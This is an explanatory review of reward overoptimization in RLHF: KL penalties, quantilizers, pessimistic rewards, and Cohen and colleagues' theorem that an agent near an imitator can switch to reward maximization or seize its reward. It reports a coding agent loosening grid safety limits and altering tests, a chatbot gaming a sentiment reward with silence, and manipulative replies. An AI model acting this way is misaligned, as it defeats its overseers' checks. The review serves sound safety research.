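A KL penalty protects against errors in the reward much better if V and X are light-tailed and independent of each other under the base model. Kwa and colleagues show that if V also has no upper limit, the average true value of the best penalized policy grows without bound as β shrinks to zero.

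This follows because the tilted policy's factor exp((V + X)/β) is the product of exp(V/β) and exp(X/β), so when V and X are independent, the policy tilts each one separately. At a given β, true value rises exactly as much as it would under a perfect reward, and the error only adds to the divergence. For example, if V and X are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and β = 0.5, the best policy raises both by 2 and diverges from the base model by 4 nats. With a perfect reward, the best policy would raise V by the same amount but diverge by 2 nats.

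This result predicts that quality won't decline, but Gao and colleagues measured a decline. Kwa and colleagues suspect that error and true value are not independent in practice, because answers with large reward errors may have features that people dislike. They also suggest that OpenAI's reward models might have had heavy-tailed errors.

An average error of zero at every level of quality is not enough either. In one of their examples, quality V follows a standard normal distribution. The error is normal with mean 0 and variance 4 when V lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. Nearly every answer with a very high score is a mediocre answer with a large positive error, so selecting for still higher scores never raises the average quality above about 1.

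Manipulation violates independence almost by definition, since the same quality that makes a manipulative reply bad also makes it overrated. Light tails don't help much in that case. The business-plan example had only three possible rewards, so its tail was extremely light, but the best policy at a low β was mostly manipulative.

### Measuring the tails of reward models

Kwa and colleagues examined two public reward models that had done reasonably well on a standard benchmark, Starling 7B and a smaller one based on Pythia 1.4B. They used both models to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and used Starling to score 16,000 short texts written by Llama 7B-chat. Pythia's scores for random tokens and Starling's scores for Llama's texts looked approximately normally distributed. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail.

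Samples of this size reveal little about answers rarer than about one in 16,000, so the researchers also ran an automated search for token sequences that Starling overrated. The highest-scoring sequence it found was extremely improbable under Llama. A policy that produced this sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama, but would raise the average reward by less than 0.03. With a heavy tail, a policy could raise the average reward a lot with only a small divergence.

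This is decent evidence that catastrophic Goodhart was not a practical problem for these two models. It is weaker evidence about the errors in the reward, because the researchers could observe only total scores. They note that light-tailed scores strongly suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are light-tailed, and that they searched a tiny fraction of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences. They also conclude that KL penalties alone can't explain why preference tuning has worked as well as it has, because the errors are probably not independent of quality.

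Other rewards may be heavy-tailed. For example, a trading agent's profits would be heavy-tailed because financial returns are. Limiting each reward to a fixed range removes the tail, but it also removes the agent's incentive to avoid losses beyond that range. The limit must apply to each answer separately. If developers instead apply a bounded function to the average reward, a policy can reach the upper limit through rare exploits while keeping its KL divergence close to zero.

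### How much information a safe reward needs

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) consider a designer who fixes a reward in advance and an agent capable enough to maximize it exactly. The reward depends only on outcomes, not on how the agent achieves them. In one example, a coding agent maintains the software of an electricity grid and earns reward for keeping outages rare and passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds. It also modifies the simulator until the tests pass. These changes create a serious risk of a blackout.

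Marklund and colleagues call a policy catastrophic if its value falls below a safety threshold V†, which they set somewhere between the values of two kinds of policy. The first is chosen with no information about the world or the designer's wishes. It is useless but fairly harmless, like an untrained robot that falls over and stays down. The second is highly competent but maximizes a reward unrelated to those wishes. It does much worse because it can rearrange the world.

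Let r* be the true reward and r̂ the proxy. If the agent's expected true reward reaches V†, their first theorem requires that

$$I(r^*;\hat r) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\alpha}\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathrm{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\|\,\mathrm{Bern}(v)\big)$$

The left side is the mutual information between the proxy and the true reward, in bits. On the right, v is slightly above the average true reward from maximizing an unrelated proxy, and Bern(v) is a coin flip that lands heads with probability v. α measures how attainable the most attainable single outcome is, averaged over the environments the agent might face.

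To see why 1/α appears, suppose that all outcomes fall into a million groups and only one group will be attainable, but the designer doesn't know which. The agent will pick the highest-ranked outcome in that group, so the proxy must rank a safe outcome first in a large share of the million groups. If the rewards of different outcomes are independent, nothing the designer learns about one group helps with another.

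Suppose V† is 0.5, v is 0.001 and α is one in a billion. The KL term is then about 4 bits, and the proxy needs at least 4 billion bits. A ranking of nine replies carries at most 18.5 bits, so the 33,000 rankings behind InstructGPT carried at most about 610,000 bits.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that rewards are independent. Under this assumption, knowing that one kind of fraud is bad tells us nothing about another, whereas developers use reward models because they generalize. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and prove a second version in which outcomes form known clusters, with equal rewards within a cluster and independent rewards between clusters. The bound has the same form, but α now refers to reaching any outcome in a cluster. They argue that this changes little, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together.

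That seems right for narrow clusters but not for broad ones. If designers could treat "the grid keeps running and nobody tampers with its safeguards" as one cluster, a capable agent could nearly always reach some outcome in it. With α at 0.5, the bound in the example falls from 4 billion bits to 8. Human preferences aren't that simple, but the size of the bound depends heavily on how far they generalize. A reward model built on a pretrained language model may also contain a great deal of information about human wishes from ordinary text, beyond what the labelers supplied.

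Marklund and colleagues consider their results applicable to rewards learned from human feedback. The results fit best when those rewards are based on long sequences of events, as with the coding agent. InstructGPT's reward is based on a single reply, which is closer to scoring an action than an outcome. The theorem also assumes that the agent knows exactly what every policy would lead to and maximizes over all of them. Marklund and colleagues leave open what happens when developers stop training early and deploy a system with fixed parameters, as they do with most assistants.

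### A level of optimization that beats doing nothing

The same paper has a more hopeful theorem, called Goldilocks' Law. It replaces the exact maximizer with an agent that maximizes λ times the expected proxy reward minus the KL divergence from a base policy, so λ plays the role of 1/β. The base policy chooses at random among the best policies available to someone with no information. For any positive amount of information, there is some proxy carrying no more than that amount and some λ at which the agent does better than the uninformed baseline. The only condition is that the base policies sometimes differ in true value.

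The reason is easiest to see at small λ, where the change in average true value is approximately

$$\lambda \;\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_0}(\text{true value},\ \text{proxy reward})$$

If a proxy is even slightly correlated with true value among the base policy's behaviors, optimizing it gently enough will help. Rare behaviors with huge proxy rewards begin to dominate only at larger λ.

The theorem shows that a good λ exists for some proxy, but a developer needs one for a particular reward model. If the covariance is negative, even the lightest optimization makes things worse, and Shapira and colleagues' results on sycophancy make this a realistic possibility for particular topics. The theorem also gives no procedure for finding λ and no estimate of how much the result will improve on the baseline.

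The theorem also compares the agent with a low baseline, an uninformed policy, whereas an assistant's base model already gives useful answers. The covariance argument still applies when the base model is the baseline, but the guarantee that a suitable proxy is very easy to obtain does not.

Marklund and colleagues' bound applies to a reward that the designer fixes before the agent learns about the world. As an alternative, they suggest that the designer keep updating the reward, or that the agent ask about outcomes it is unsure of. The designer would then not need to anticipate every situation.

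### Sampling from the top fraction

Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a more direct limit on optimization, called a quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that a quantilizer ranks the behaviors of a base distribution by expected reward and picks at random from the top fraction q. A 0.1-quantilizer, for example, picks from the top 10%. At q = 1, a quantilizer imitates the base distribution, and as q approaches zero, it approaches a maximizer restricted to behaviors the base distribution might produce.

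Since a quantilizer keeps a fraction q of the base probability and rescales it to 1, it makes no answer more than 1/q times as likely. For any harm h(y) that is never negative,

$$Q_q(y) \le \frac{\pi_0(y)}{q} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \mathbb{E}_{Q_q}[h] \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[h]$$

The designer doesn't need to know which answers are harmful or how the reward model misjudges them.

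A KL budget gives no such guarantee. The next table compares a quantilizer with the worst case under a KL budget of the same size, log(1/q), for an answer that the base model gives once in a million times.

| q | KL (nats) | Highest probability under a quantilizer | Highest probability under the KL budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.3 | 1 in 100,000 | 20% |
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 1 in 10,000 | 38% |
| 0.001 | 6.9 | 1 in 1,000 | 55% |

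The difference arises because KL divergence averages the logarithm of the probability ratio over answers, while a quantilizer caps that ratio for every answer. Best-of-n sampling also caps the ratio, so choosing the best of 100 replies multiplies expected harm by at most 100, however the reward model scores them.

A KL penalty does imply a limit on the ratio if the rewards are bounded. The best policy can't multiply any answer's probability by more than exp(R/β), where R is the difference between the highest and lowest reward. In the business-plan example R is 2, so the limit is about 55 at β = 0.5 but about 485 million at β = 0.1.

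*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) restates Taylor's theorems and extends them to other assumptions. Under Taylor's assumptions, no policy has a better worst-case guarantee than a quantilizer. If a policy multiplies some answer's probability by more than 1/q, all the hidden harm might lie in that answer. Carey's forum post *When to use quantilization* applies this argument to agents that maximize reward plus a bonus for choosing probable actions. Such an agent tends to settle on one action, and that action's hidden harm could be unlimited when there are many possible actions.

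The guarantee holds only if hidden benefits are limited. Suppose the 10% of base answers with the highest proxy reward each do hidden harm of 900, while the other 90% each bring hidden benefits of 100. These effects average to zero under the base model, so it looks safe, but a 0.1-quantilizer keeps only the harmful answers. Carey shows that if hidden benefits and harms are both unlimited, only exact imitation of the base distribution has any guarantee. If the harms are limited but the benefits are not, either imitation or full optimization gives a better guarantee than quantilizing.

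Other weaknesses come from the base distribution. If actions drawn from it occasionally do enormous harm, a hundred times their average harm may be intolerable. Cohen and colleagues consider KL limits unreliable for advanced agents when the base model only predicts what a trusted policy would do. MIRI reports that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games, and the same difficulty arises in conversations. An assistant that chooses each of ten replies with a 0.1-quantilizer could make a particular sequence of replies 10¹⁰ times as likely as it is under the base distribution.

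Heavy-tailed errors in the reward can also make quantilizing useless. Picking from the top fraction q is the same as conditioning on a score above some threshold, which Kwa and colleagues analyze separately. If the error is independent of true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true value returns to the base model's level as q shrinks. A very selective quantilizer would then gain nothing over the base model, although the bound on expected harm would still hold at each q.

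Carey tested quantilizers in three simple environments, using human demonstrations as the base distribution. In pinball, for example, the agent's reward was the ordinary score, but the designer also disliked a trick in which the player traps the ball between two bumpers. In all three environments, reinforcement learning agents exploited the proxy reward and got lower true scores than quantilizers. A 0.01-quantilizer was substantially better than plain imitation at making a simulated one-legged robot hop, but quantilizers were somewhat worse than imitation at pinball and at driving a car up a hill. The theoretical guarantee applied only in pinball, so it did not ensure that quantilizing was better than imitation.

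### Pessimistic rewards and other distances

Developers can try to make the reward model underrate answers that its training data barely covers, instead of limiting the policy. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (Xu, Kang and colleagues, 2025) starts with an ordinary reward model and uses best-of-n sampling to find the answers it scores highest. The method then trains the model to lower those scores relative to the scores of a reference policy's answers, while still predicting the human comparisons. The answers lose their high scores unless the comparisons support them. The process repeats with the revised reward model.

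They prove that best-of-n sampling with the resulting reward model does nearly as well as best-of-n with any other reward model in the same class, provided the comparisons adequately cover the answers the other model would select. The gap shrinks as one over the square root of the number of comparisons. The proof assumes that rewards are bounded and that the class includes the true reward.

The main experiment used 1-billion-parameter Pythia models to summarize Reddit posts. A larger language model compared each summary with one written by a person. The table shows how often the larger model preferred the policy's summary after PPO training.

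| Reward model | Win rate with KL penalty | KL (nats) | Win rate without penalty | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 9.2 | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% | 11.6 | 40.8% | 114.0 |

Without a penalty, the policy trained on the ordinary reward model collapsed, but the one trained on the pessimistic reward model did not. The latter scored 40.8%, practically the same as the 40.2% that the ordinary method achieved with a penalty, so the pessimistic model helped here mainly by removing the need for a penalty rather than by improving the summaries. The result also shows that a large KL divergence doesn't by itself mean poor answers.

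But closeness to the base model no longer protects against rare answers when the policy is 114 nats from it. A policy that far away can always give an answer that the base model gives once in 10⁴⁹ times, so safety depends entirely on the reward. Pessimism corrects scores where comparisons are scarce, but the reward model will still reproduce any liking for flattery or manipulation that raters reliably showed.

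Another approach is to keep the penalty but change the measure of distance. Xu and colleagues compared their method with DPO and with χPO, which uses chi-squared divergence:

$$\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_y \frac{\pi(y \mid x)^2}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} - 1$$

Chi-squared divergence depends on the probability ratio itself instead of its logarithm, so it rises much faster when a policy makes rare answers common. A 0.01-quantilizer has a chi-squared divergence of 99. Under a limit of 99, a tuned policy could give a one-in-a-million answer about 1% of the time, compared with 0.01% for the quantilizer and up to 38% under the matching KL limit. For a one-in-a-trillion answer, the chi-squared limit allows 0.001%, while the KL limit still allows 18%.

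In Xu and colleagues' tests, χPO did about as well as DPO on summaries, beating human writers 39.2% of the time to DPO's 38.8%. It did slightly worse than DPO at writing positive movie reviews. These averages provide no evidence about answers as rare as one in a million, where the choice of distance matters most.

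## Can a policy close to the pretrained model still maximize reward?

The usefulness of a KL limit depends on the base model. Developers might want an assistant to avoid whatever trusted people would avoid, but they can only measure its distance from a model that imitates those people. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen and colleagues argue that a capable agent could stay close to the imitator and still do things that none of those people would do.

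### Close to the imitator, far from the people

Suppose trusted teachers never insult a student. An imitator watches 98 lessons and estimates the chance of an insult with Laplace's rule, which adds one imaginary lesson with an insult and one without, giving 1 in 100. This is a good imitation by the usual measure, since the teachers' divergence from the imitator is only 0.01 nats. A tuned policy that insults students in 1 lesson in 100 has zero divergence from the imitator, but infinite divergence from the teachers, because it does something they never do.

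Cohen and colleagues prove the general point with a two-outcome example of this kind. Training the imitator to predict people keeps their divergence from it small, and a KL penalty keeps the tuned policy's divergence from the imitator small, but neither limits the tuned policy's divergence from the people.

More data helps in familiar situations. After 98 lessons without an insult, making an insult certain requires a KL divergence of 4.6 nats from the imitator. After a million such lessons, it requires 13.8 nats. The paper's main theorem, however, concerns situations that are new to the imitator.

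### Why more data doesn't raise the price

The theorem assumes an ideal imitator based on Solomonoff induction. This imitator considers every computer program that could have produced the teachers' actions. Each program's starting weight halves with every extra bit of length, and the imitator updates the weights by Bayes' rule as it observes more actions.

One program might reproduce the teachers exactly. Another might reproduce them until the school's first power cut and then search for the actions that earn the most reward. The two make identical predictions until the power cut, so the imitator can't tell them apart however many lessons it watches before then. If the second program is Δ bits longer, its weight stays at 2^−Δ times the weight of the first.

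Every program has a modified version like this. Together, the modified versions hold at least 2^−Δ of the total weight when the power cut comes. The imitator therefore gives any sequence of actions at least 2^−Δ times the probability that the reward-maximizing policy π gives it, and

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) \;\le\; \Delta \log 2, \qquad \Delta = K(E) + K(U) + K(c) + d$$

Here π₀ is the imitator, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes something. E is the new event, U is the reward, and d covers the fixed code for the search and the switch. The number c tells the search how much reward to aim for. It also depends on how probable the imitator found the history so far, which makes K(c) the hardest term to estimate. (The published theorem divides by log 2 instead of multiplying, which gives a looser bound that is still valid.)

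The bound covers the rest of the agent's life, because the imitator predicts reward-maximizing actions after a few have occurred. It also has no term for the amount of training data. More data can matter only because more of the simple events will already have occurred, so the next new one takes longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues show that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur eventually grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity, including the logarithm of the logarithm of time. One reason is that reaching a particular time step is itself an event, and some very large numbers, such as a trillion, have short descriptions.

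An agent can also imitate the pretrained model until a suitable event occurs. Imitation uses none of the KL budget, so the agent can save all of it for the switch away from imitation.

The earlier ceiling on rare answers depended on how improbable they were under the base model. The theorem limits how improbable a reward-maximizing policy can be under an ideal imitator after a simple new event. If the budget exceeds that bound, the best policy within the budget earns at least as much reward as the policy in the proof, so an exact optimizer will get close to the maximum. Whether this is dangerous depends on a separate premise. Cohen and colleagues consider an agent that could seize control of its own reward, in a setting where doing so is the only way to keep reward near its maximum permanently.

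The paper describes the constant d as small, but a budget of 10 nats covers only about 14 extra bits of program. If the event, the reward and the search code take 1,000 bits, the bound is 693 nats, and the theorem doesn't show that a 10-nat budget would permit the switch. The theorem is more worrying for long-running agents with a per-token limit. At 0.02 nats per token, the total budget reaches 693 nats after about 35,000 tokens.

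### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues also tested whether reinforcement learning would exploit a real imitator. The base model was pretrained Mixtral-8x7B. An agent built on it wrote the teacher's lines in a conversation, and the base model wrote the student's. After each student reply, a sentiment classifier gave the agent a reward between 0 and 1, with higher scores for more positive replies. An episode ended when the transcript reached 256 tokens.

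The researchers first tried a fixed KL penalty per token, as in InstructGPT, but it was hard to tune. The penalty stopped restraining the agent once it found a strategy with a high enough reward, and a penalty large enough to restrain it prevented any learning. They switched to a network that enforces a KL budget for the whole episode. At each token, the network sets how much of the remaining budget to use, then mixes its own outputs with Mixtral's probabilities to use that amount. They trained it with PPO for 6 million steps, raising the budget to 10 or 20 nats over the first half.

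With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the classifier gave each empty reply a neutral score of 0.5. This gave a high total reward because more short exchanges fit in an episode. If a cheerful exchange takes 32 tokens and a silent one takes 8, an episode has room for 8 cheerful exchanges worth at most 8 points, or 32 silent ones worth 16. The agent also changed from double to single spacing, which made room for still more replies.

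With a budget of 10 nats, the agent couldn't change the spacing and was only moderately successful at keeping the conversation silent. In both cases, it used much of its budget in the first few replies. After several empty lines, Mixtral itself assigned high probability to more empty lines, so continuing used very little of the budget.

GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of transcripts. The table shows how often it chose the less optimized of the two.

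| Comparison | Less optimized judged better | Less optimized judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model against 10-nat agent | 84.7% | 71.0% |
| Pretrained model against 20-nat agent | 88.7% | 96.0% |
| 10-nat agent against 20-nat agent | 82.3% | 85.7% |

The researchers ran three experiments with a KL budget of 20 nats and four with 10, but discarded one of the 10-nat runs because its agent earned much less reward than the others. Discarding it is reasonable for studying what a budget permits, since a poorly trained agent doesn't test the limit, but it makes the results less useful for predicting what a given training run will produce. Weak optimization may have kept that agent from fully learning the high-reward strategy, even though the KL budget would have allowed it.

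The researchers then retrained the agents on episodes of 512 tokens with the same total budgets, which halved the average divergence per token. Empty replies remained about as frequent with a budget of 10 nats and became more frequent with 20. After the agent has used part of its budget to switch to empty replies, a longer episode mostly adds more of them.

### How far the experiment supports the theorem

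Cohen and colleagues use the silent teacher to argue that the agent was further from the people than from the imitator. A divergence of 10 nats can make a behavior certain only if its base rate is at least about one in 22,000. They find it implausible that, in even one in 22,000 real conversations, a teacher would repeatedly say nothing to a student who has just said, "I didn't want to bother you." If so, the agent diverged from the real conversations by more than 10 nats.

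This is a judgment about human conversations, not a measurement, and it is most convincing if the agent is always silent. If the agent falls silent only half the time, 10 nats is enough to allow a behavior that occurs once in two billion conversations. Mixtral also imitates documents rather than teachers, and its training text may well include blank worksheets and broken transcripts in which a speaker's name is followed by nothing. That would explain the silence without any uncertainty about what teachers do, but it would still be a reason not to treat a pretrained model as a stand-in for trusted people.

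The experiment leaves out one step of the theoretical argument. In the theorem, the policy is simple because "maximize the reward" is a short instruction, whereas silence is simple for other reasons and happened to earn a high reward. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that the base model and the training were too weak to show the full failure. They call the result bad but not catastrophic, which seems right for a teacher whose silence might seem condescending.

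They also acknowledge that Solomonoff induction is an unrealistic algorithm, but defend it as a formal version of extremely careful and open-minded reasoning. They suggest that a failure there should worry people who build increasingly careful predictors. But the ideal imitator also differs from a language model in how much computation it can use. The program in the proof is short, but it has to search through possible policies, which could take an enormous amount of computation. Solomonoff induction doesn't penalize this, because it penalizes programs only for their length. A language model does a limited amount of computation per token and can't predict actions that it can't work out.

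In chess, "play the best move" is a short instruction, but a pretrained model that plays poorly might give the best move a probability of only 30%, even when it has correctly identified the player as strong. Each best move then adds about 1.2 nats of KL divergence from the pretrained model, and this continues for as long as the agent plays this way, reaching 48 nats over 40 moves. Switching to silence adds little further divergence after the switch, because the model can predict each new empty line very well. The theorem's warning therefore applies first to behaviors that the pretrained model can already carry out, such as flattery or a familiar sales pitch, and would extend to more elaborate strategies as models become able to predict them.

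One reader of Cohen and colleagues' post on the forum LessWrong compared the result to adversarial examples, in which a tiny change to an image makes a classifier mislabel it. The reader suggested checking that an answer looks normal at several scales, from single tokens to a summary of the whole text. A summary of the silent lesson would look very odd, but testing would be needed to show whether a model would also give it a low probability.

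### An imitator that asks for help

As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose changing the base model while keeping the KL limit. The new base model comes from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021). This imitator keeps a set of plausible models of the person it imitates. It gives each action the lowest probability that any of these models assigns to it, and with the remaining probability it asks the person for help.

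Suppose that two models of a teacher remain plausible in some new situation, and that they have equal weight.

| Next action | Model 1 | Model 2 | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praise the student | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Correct the student | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Say nothing | 0 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Ask for help | – | – | – | 0.20 |

An ordinary Bayesian imitator uses the average, so a policy that always says nothing diverges from it by only 3 nats. The same policy's divergence from the pessimistic imitator is infinite, so it exceeds any finite budget.

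If the true model of the person is in the plausible set, the pessimistic imitator never gives an action more probability than the person would. A policy therefore diverges from this imitator at least as much as it diverges from the person, so a limit on its divergence from the imitator also limits its divergence from the person. Cohen and colleagues summarize the change as replacing "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do".

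A number α controls how many models count as plausible. A model stays in the plausible set if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and every more probable model. The true model stays in the set forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its initial weight. If w is one in a million, setting α to one in 100 million makes this probability at least 99%. A smaller α is safer, but it keeps more models whose predictions can differ, so the imitator asks for help more often.

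Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the imitator's requests for help become rare over time, because the sum of the cubes of their probabilities is finite. They tested the imitator on a toy travel agency problem, where it learned to choose restaurants for three fussy clients from an employee who knew their tastes. It considered about half a million models of the employee. Over 20 runs of 32,768 time steps, it asked for help an average of 487 times per run, and no client quit. The theoretical guarantee is far weaker than this performance. If every model starts with the same weight, the bound on the sum of cubes is about 10⁵⁰, which is too large to limit the number of requests in a run of this length.

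The toy problem is small enough to compute exactly, but nobody knows how to do the same with a language model. Cohen and colleagues call their remedy intractable and have not tested it experimentally. Developers could train several models and use the lowest probability any of them assigns, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse this where catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the models cover every relevant possibility. The proof also assumes that the true model is among those the imitator considers, which is unrealistic when the imitator is copying a real person. Choosing α requires an estimate of the true model's initial weight, and Cohen, Hutter and Nanda can offer no general guidance on how to make one.

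Even a working version would make an agent less capable, because an agent that stays close to human behavior can't use methods that no person would think of, including good ones. One LessWrong commenter wondered whether imitation is really more limited than reward, since anyone who can extend past rewards to a new situation can probably also extend normal behavior to it. Another replied that people can sensibly reward a cure for malaria even if they wouldn't have taken some of the steps toward it themselves. Cohen and colleagues accept the loss of ability and aim for performance that is "decently" superhuman without being catastrophic.

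### Work since 2024

Cohen and colleagues published a peer-reviewed version at the 2025 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence. Nobody appears to have published a replication of the teacher experiment, but related theoretical work has continued.

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) uses the ideal predictor's open-mindedness as a safeguard. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent starts out believing that a large negative reward, −L, is also possible. After a long run of good rewards, it believes it could lose far more from anything new than it could gain. A trusted mentor takes over whenever the agent's predicted value falls to −1 or below. With L = 999, a 0.2% chance of permanent disaster is enough to trigger this. A simple new event triggers the takeover because the predictor can't rule out that the event leads to disaster, just as Cohen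 and colleagues' imitator couldn't rule out a change in the teachers' behavior.

If L is large enough, the agent never causes a sufficiently simple event unless a mentor has caused it first. The required L doubles with every extra bit needed to describe the event. The agent also learns to do about as well as its best mentor while calling on mentors less and less often. However, it avoids good new events as well as bad ones, and it might build a successor without the safeguard. The agent is not computable, and Ebtekar and Cohen say experiments are still needed. They cite the pessimistic reward model of Xu and colleagues as evidence that developers can train pessimism into neural networks.

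*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) also studies agents that can consult a mentor. Most earlier theory of this kind guaranteed only safety, but this paper proves that an agent can also earn high reward when some mistakes are permanent.

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) presents a method that works with existing models, provided they report the probabilities of their answers. It draws an answer from one of several models at random, then compares the probabilities that all the models give it. If there are three models and the developer trusts that at least two are safe, the method accepts the answer with a probability equal to the average of the two lowest probabilities divided by the average of all three. An answer with probabilities of 0.10, 0.11 and 0.12 is accepted 95% of the time, while an answer that one model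 gives a probability of 0.3 and the others give zero is never accepted. After R rejected answers, the method declines to respond.

The chance of an unsafe answer is at most R times the average for the two safest models, and the developer doesn't need to know which models those are. For example, if each of those two gives an unsafe answer once in a million times and R is 10, the combined system does so at most once in 100,000 times. The main practical difficulty is that even harmless language models may overlap very little in the long answers they are likely to give, so the combined system might often decline to answer. The method also can't remove a fault that all the models share, and models trained on much the same web text could share quite a few.

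## How strongly are current assistants optimized?

A KL penalty or a short training run keeps an assistant away from the highest-scoring answers only if the penalty is strong enough or the run is short enough. Published training recipes usually give the KL coefficient β and some measure of training length. A few also report the divergence that training produced.

### Published recipes from 2022 to 2026

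InstructGPT's developers set β to 0.02 and trained on 256,000 sampled replies. When they varied β, human ratings were best around 0.01 to 0.02 and poor at 0 and 2. Even raising β to 2 did not restore the performance their smallest model had lost on standard benchmarks, but mixing in pretraining text did.

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained an assistant at Anthropic with a β of only 0.001. They thought that the penalty had little effect during most of training and "might actually be wholly unnecessary". The measured divergence typically stayed below 100 nats. Their reward was the preference model's raw score, so by the earlier crossover rule, the best policy at β = 0.001 favors an answer that was initially a trillion times rarer than its rival as soon as it scores 0.028 points higher. With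 that lead, a judge would pick it 50.7% of the time. That policy is practically an unrestricted maximizer. If the assistant was weakly optimized, it was because training stopped early, not because of the penalty.

Bai and colleagues also looked for overoptimization by splitting their comparisons in half, training one preference model on each half, and optimizing policies against only one of the models. The two models' scores agreed early in training and then diverged, at about 150,000 samples according to Lambert's *Over Optimization*. Some early policies were overoptimized for harmlessness and underoptimized for helpfulness, and recommended therapy or other professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. The same assistant can therefore be strongly optimized on some prompts and weakly on others.

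*Llama 2* (2023) describes five successive versions of Meta's chat model. The developers trained the first four using only best-of-n sampling and further training on the selected answers, then added PPO. The PPO runs lasted 200 to 400 steps of 512 replies each, and the developers used held-out prompts to decide when to stop. They saw no sign that their reward models had diverged from human preferences, and suggested that the repeated updates might be helping to prevent this.

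Most of the recent open recipes are for reasoning models. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) trains R1-Zero directly from a pretrained model on tasks with checkable answers, and R1 in several stages that also include preference rewards. *Through the Valley* (2025) trains small reasoning models. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) repeats the later training stages of OLMo 2 1B, and *DeepTool* (2026) trains a model to use tools while it reasons.

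| Recipe | Method | KL coefficient | Length of reinforcement learning | Measured KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (2022) | PPO | 0.02 | 256,000 replies | – |
| Anthropic's assistant (2022) | PPO | 0.001 | Repeated rounds, a new model each time | Typically under 100 nats |
| Llama 2, 7B and 13B (2023) | PPO | 0.01 | 200–400 steps | – |
| Llama 2, 34B and 70B (2023) | Best-of-n, then PPO | 0.005 | 200–400 steps | – |
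| DeepSeek-R1-Zero (2025) | GRPO | 0.001 | 10,400 steps | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | GRPO | 0.001 | 1,700 steps in the second stage | – |
| *Through the Valley* (2025) | GRPO | 0.0001 | – | – |
| OLMo 2 1B, retrained (2026) | Policy gradient, group-normalized | 0.01 | Two stages | – |
| *DeepTool* (2026) | GRPO | 0 | Up to 1,000 steps | – |

The number of sampled replies is easier to compare than the coefficients. At 512 replies per step, R1-Zero's run used about 5.3 million, about 20 times as many as InstructGPT's. In R1's second stage, DeepSeek used preference rewards only in the last 400 steps, because it found that longer training on them may lead to reward hacking (high scores without the intended quality). If the batch size stayed the same, those steps used about 200,000 replies, including some to reasoning questions, which is close to the totals for InstructGPT and Llama 2. In these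 recipes, optimization for human approval is still about as brief as in 2022, though optimization on checkable tasks has become much longer.

### Why the coefficients are hard to compare

The effect of a penalty coefficient depends on the scale of the rewards, which differs between recipes. Bai and colleagues didn't rescale their rewards, but Llama 2's developers "whitened" theirs before applying the penalty. Whitening normally means shifting and rescaling the rewards to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so at β = 0.01 each nat of KL divergence lowers the reward by a hundredth of a standard deviation.

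GRPO rescales rewards separately for each question. It subtracts the average reward of the group of sampled answers and divides by the group's standard deviation, which for pass-or-fail rewards is about √(p(1 − p)), where p is the success rate. Dividing the reward by a number has the same effect as multiplying β by it, so relative to the original reward the coefficient is roughly

$$\beta_{\text{effective}} \approx \beta\,\sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

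The penalty is weakest on the questions the model solves least often. With β = 0.001, its weight is 0.0005 for a question the model solves half the time and 0.0001 for one it solves once in 100 attempts.

The OLMo 2 recipe multiplies the checker's score by 10 and uses a penalty coefficient of 0.01. In the plain penalized objective, this would be equivalent to using a coefficient of 0.001 with the original score. But the recipe normalizes rewards within each group, and if this includes dividing by the standard deviation, the factor of 10 cancels out.

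Conventions also differ. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) weights the reward by 1 − β and the divergence by β, so a β of 0.5 corresponds to 1 in the usual formula. Lambert notes that standard RLHF subtracts the penalty from the reward, while GRPO adds it to the training loss. The DPO stage of the OLMo 2 recipe divides each answer's log-probability ratio by the answer's length, so its β of 5 corresponds to about 0.01 in ordinary DPO for answers of 500 tokens.

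### Training without a penalty

Dymetman points out that when β is zero, the objective contains no reference to the base model. GRPO and PPO still limit how far a single update can move the policy, but this doesn't limit the total distance it can move over a thousand updates.

Developers have been more willing to drop the penalty for reasoning tasks, where there is no reward model to exploit. *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025) reports that dropping it made little difference in a test with Qwen3-1.7B. GRPO raised average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks from 41.5% to 53.4% with the penalty and to 54.0% without it.

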